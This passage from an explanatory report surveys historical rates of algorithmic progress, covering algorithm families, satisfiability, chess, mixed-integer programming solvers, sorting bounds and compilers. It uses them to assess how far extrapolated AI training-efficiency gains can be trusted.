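| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

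The typical family therefore fell well short of doubling each year, even with a billion items. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these families, researchers had switched from a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with n to one whose number of steps grows only as a power of n.

The yearly rates are averages over long periods, and few algorithm families improved in more than a handful of those years. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. A family whose running time fell from n² to n log n once in 60 years would average about 20% improvement a year at a million items, even though nothing changed in the other 59 years.

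One of the fastest improvements was in finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps. Methods that took n² and then n log n steps followed within two years, and in 1982 Kadane found one that took about n. For a million numbers, this cut the steps by a factor of a trillion in five years, equivalent to doubling efficiency every six or seven weeks. Extrapolating the trend from 1982 would have failed immediately, because any method has to read every number at least once, so Kadane's could be improved only by a constant factor.

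Progress also slowed across the whole survey. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson don't know why, but they suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical best, that the easy improvements had run out, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

### Measured performance in six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used contest results, ratings and records to examine how well programs performed.

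| Field | Data | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (whether a logical formula can be true) | Contests from 2007 to 2011 | 12–29% less time per problem each year |
| Chess and Go | Ratings over three to four decades | About 50 rating points a year in chess and one handicap stone a year in Go |
| Factoring large numbers | Records since the 1970s | 5.5 more digits a year |
| Physics simulations | Published examples | About half of the gain came from software |
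| Planning and scheduling | Solver releases and test problems | Yearly doubling for some solvers, less consistent elsewhere |
| Machine learning | Tests of speech, translation and vision | Gains in accuracy were shrinking |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, that implies a doubling time of two to four years for algorithms. The estimate is rough because her sources often didn't separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains. For example, the computing time spent on record factorisations rose about 10,000-fold after 1990. The satisfiability figures are also uncertain, because Grace's summary gives 5–15% a year, which is lower than the figures in her tables.

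A forecaster who extrapolated the plateau in machine learning in 2013 would have missed the faster progress that followed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had told a colleague that returns were diminishing in language and vision, where he thought software usually stalled well below human ability. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20–50%. By 2017, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, had added a note to Grace's findings that machine learning had since progressed faster.

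### Planning software

The council's example was linear programming, which finds the best plan when the costs and constraints are simple sums. A company might use it to find the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, and is much harder to solve.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran old and new programs on the same modern computer. An earlier study they reviewed had found that better algorithms made a commercial linear solver about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001, a doubling every 17 months. In their own tests, the best available solvers became only about nine times faster over the next two decades, a doubling every six years. The two studies used different programs and test problems, but the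 difference is large enough to suggest a real slowdown.

Estimates for mixed-integer programming disagree much more. Hernandez and Brown cite software gains that doubled speed every 13 months for 21 years. Two statistics papers repeat similar cumulative figures from other sources. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a 580,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2013, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015. Direct comparisons of old and new programs show much smaller gains.

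| Period | Gain from software | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2013 | 580,000-fold | 14 months | *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* |
| 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 2.6 years | Earlier study cited by Koch and colleagues |
| 2002–2012 | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years | Earlier study cited by Koch and colleagues |
| 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 3.5 years | Koch and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement is about how to count problems that the old program couldn't solve. The 1991 version of one solver finished 15% of a large test set within a limit of about eight hours, while the 2007 version finished 67%. An analyst has to assign a time to each failure. On one test set, Koch and colleagues got a 37-fold gain when they counted each failure as one hour and a 335-fold gain when they counted it as 24 hours. With a heavy penalty for failures, the gain exceeded 8,000-fold.

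Their own 50-fold figure covers only the problems that both generations of software could solve. It leaves out 149 of the 240 problems in a standard test set because none of the old solvers could finish them in a day. The new solvers took 104 seconds on them on average. The figure therefore understates progress, but no single factor would describe that progress properly. The same difficulty arises in AI when an old model can't reach a passing score with any realistic amount of compute.

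One of the largest speedups came from an old idea. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a solver release that was almost ten times faster than the one before, mainly because its developers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published an important type by 1960, at least 30 years before that release. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers switched off one type of cutting plane at a time. Removing Gomory's type, the oldest, slowed the solver most.

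Efficiency can therefore rise quickly while developers work through a backlog of old ideas, even if they are finding few new ones. Someone who extrapolates the rise will expect it to continue after the backlog runs out.

Linear programming also shows a weakness in Sherry and Thompson's measure. The simplex method of 1947 can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but solvers use it because it usually works well. The ellipsoid method of 1979 has a far better worst-case guarantee, but it is too slow and numerically unstable to be practical, and Huang and colleagues know of no widely used solver that includes it. A survey of worst-case guarantees would count the 1979 method as a breakthrough but miss most of the thousandfold gain that users later received.

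### Sorting and compilers

Mathematicians can prove how little room sorting algorithms have left to improve. A program that can learn about a list of n items only by comparing two at a time needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. This is because the list has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and k yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them.

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than about 19 million, so no future comparison-based method can reduce that worst case by even 3%. Programmers can still make each comparison faster, but that improves speed only by a constant factor.

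A lower bound applies only to the task and operations that its proof assumes, so algorithm designers can also avoid the bound on sorting by changing the problem. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can sort them by counting how often each number occurs, without comparing any of them. Sherry and Thompson estimate that this method, counting sort, takes about 4n steps for n items.

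Compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions, have improved much more slowly than planning software. In 1998 Todd Proebsting estimated that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that compiler optimisations made programs about four times faster, or two doublings, over about 36 years of research. He chose these round numbers partly so that the 18 years would echo the 18 months of Moore's law.

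Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the estimate by running standard programs with optimisation switched on and off. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster and scientific ones 8.1 times faster. Spread over the 45 years since compiler research began, those gains imply doubling times of about 26 and 15 years. Scott acknowledges that even with optimisation off, a modern compiler uses some improved techniques, so the test may understate progress.

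A 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, compares two versions of one compiler released about ten years apart. Code from the newer version typically ran 10–20% faster, while Proebsting's rate implies about 50%. The newer version also took about twice as long to produce optimised code. One engineer ran this informal test on a program he had already tuned carefully by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

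### How large steps can look like steady growth

Performance on an individual problem often improves in one large step. Grace reproduces historical solution times collected by João Marques-Silva, a satisfiability researcher. On one problem, the best program took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000-fold. Over the next five years, it sped up only another 11-fold. Faster hardware may have contributed to these gains, but it can't account for most of a jump that size in two years.

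Koch and colleagues describe a similar sequence in planning software. A problem first becomes solvable, almost always because of a better algorithm. Hardware and software then both make it faster to solve until it is easy, and after that most gains come from hardware. When researchers published one very large linear problem in 2008, no program could solve it. A year later, a program solved it in 139 days. Modern software on a larger computer solves it in 16.5 hours.

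Averaging over many such problems can produce a smooth curve. Suppose a test set contains 100 problems, and researchers eventually find one trick for each that makes it 1,000 times faster to solve, with no other improvement. If they find five tricks a year, the average speed-up (the geometric mean, which is standard for such data) grows by 41% a year. It doubles about every two years for 20 years, even though each problem improves in a single jump. Growth then stops in year 21 without slowing first.

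Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the smooth 13-month trend in solvers to this kind of averaging. AI capability indexes also combine many tests, so a smooth index doesn't mean that each skill improves steadily. In the training experiments on language models, a few large steps similarly accounted for most of the efficiency gain.

Grace found that progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found rare, large improvements. This is partly because Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, which excludes most of the small refinements programmers make between breakthroughs. Grace's performance data include those refinements, but her data also contain jumps. For example, almost all the progress in chess software between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come at once.

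### How well the comparison fits AI

About half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families made almost no progress, but AI training has already become much more efficient, so it is more useful to compare it with fields that have improved for some time. Mixed-integer programming is the best precedent for a steady yearly doubling, with a doubling every 13 months for 21 years. That is about 19 doublings, almost enough to close a gap of 10^6.

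That precedent is also an extreme case. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where more progress had been measured over the same period, and Grace notes that mixed-integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much. A forecaster who treats it as typical assumes that AI will improve as fast as one of the fastest-improving fields on record. That may be reasonable, since most published rates for language models are even faster, but those rates cover much shorter periods.

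The satisfiability data give some idea of how much the choice of problems affects measured progress. Contest organisers choose problems without knowing how much faster they will be solved in future, and solution times in contests fell 12–29% a year. Marques-Silva chose his problems afterwards to illustrate rapid progress, and some could be solved thousands of times faster within two years.

Selection also affects measurements of machine learning. A task that no AI system can yet do has no measured rate of efficiency growth, so it doesn't lower the average. Grace adds that easily measured qualities may improve faster, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work, so the published rates may overstate progress on skills such as choosing a research question.

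The comparison may be too pessimistic about machine learning, which has no known lower bound like the one for sorting, at least for broad tasks such as answering questions or doing research. The proof for sorting relies on an exact definition of the task and a fixed set of permitted operations, which these broad tasks lack. Sherry and Thompson also studied only exact algorithms with guaranteed answers. Machine learning methods are mostly approximate, so developers can accept a few more errors to save a lot of compute. However, the lack of a proved limit doesn't guarantee rapid progress. Some algorithm families may have stalled because they received little attention or because their problems remained too hard to solve at any useful size.

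Progress in algorithms may also depend on progress in hardware, because researchers may have plenty of promising ideas that they can't explore until computers get faster. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias suggests this as a reason algorithms and hardware have often advanced at similar rates.

Planning software offers a limited test of whether algorithmic progress depends on faster hardware. Koch and colleagues think that speed-ups from hardware have mostly ended, partly because solvers gain little from processors with more cores. New releases still bring significant algorithmic improvements, which suggests that faster hardware isn't essential to progress in this field. But each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems.
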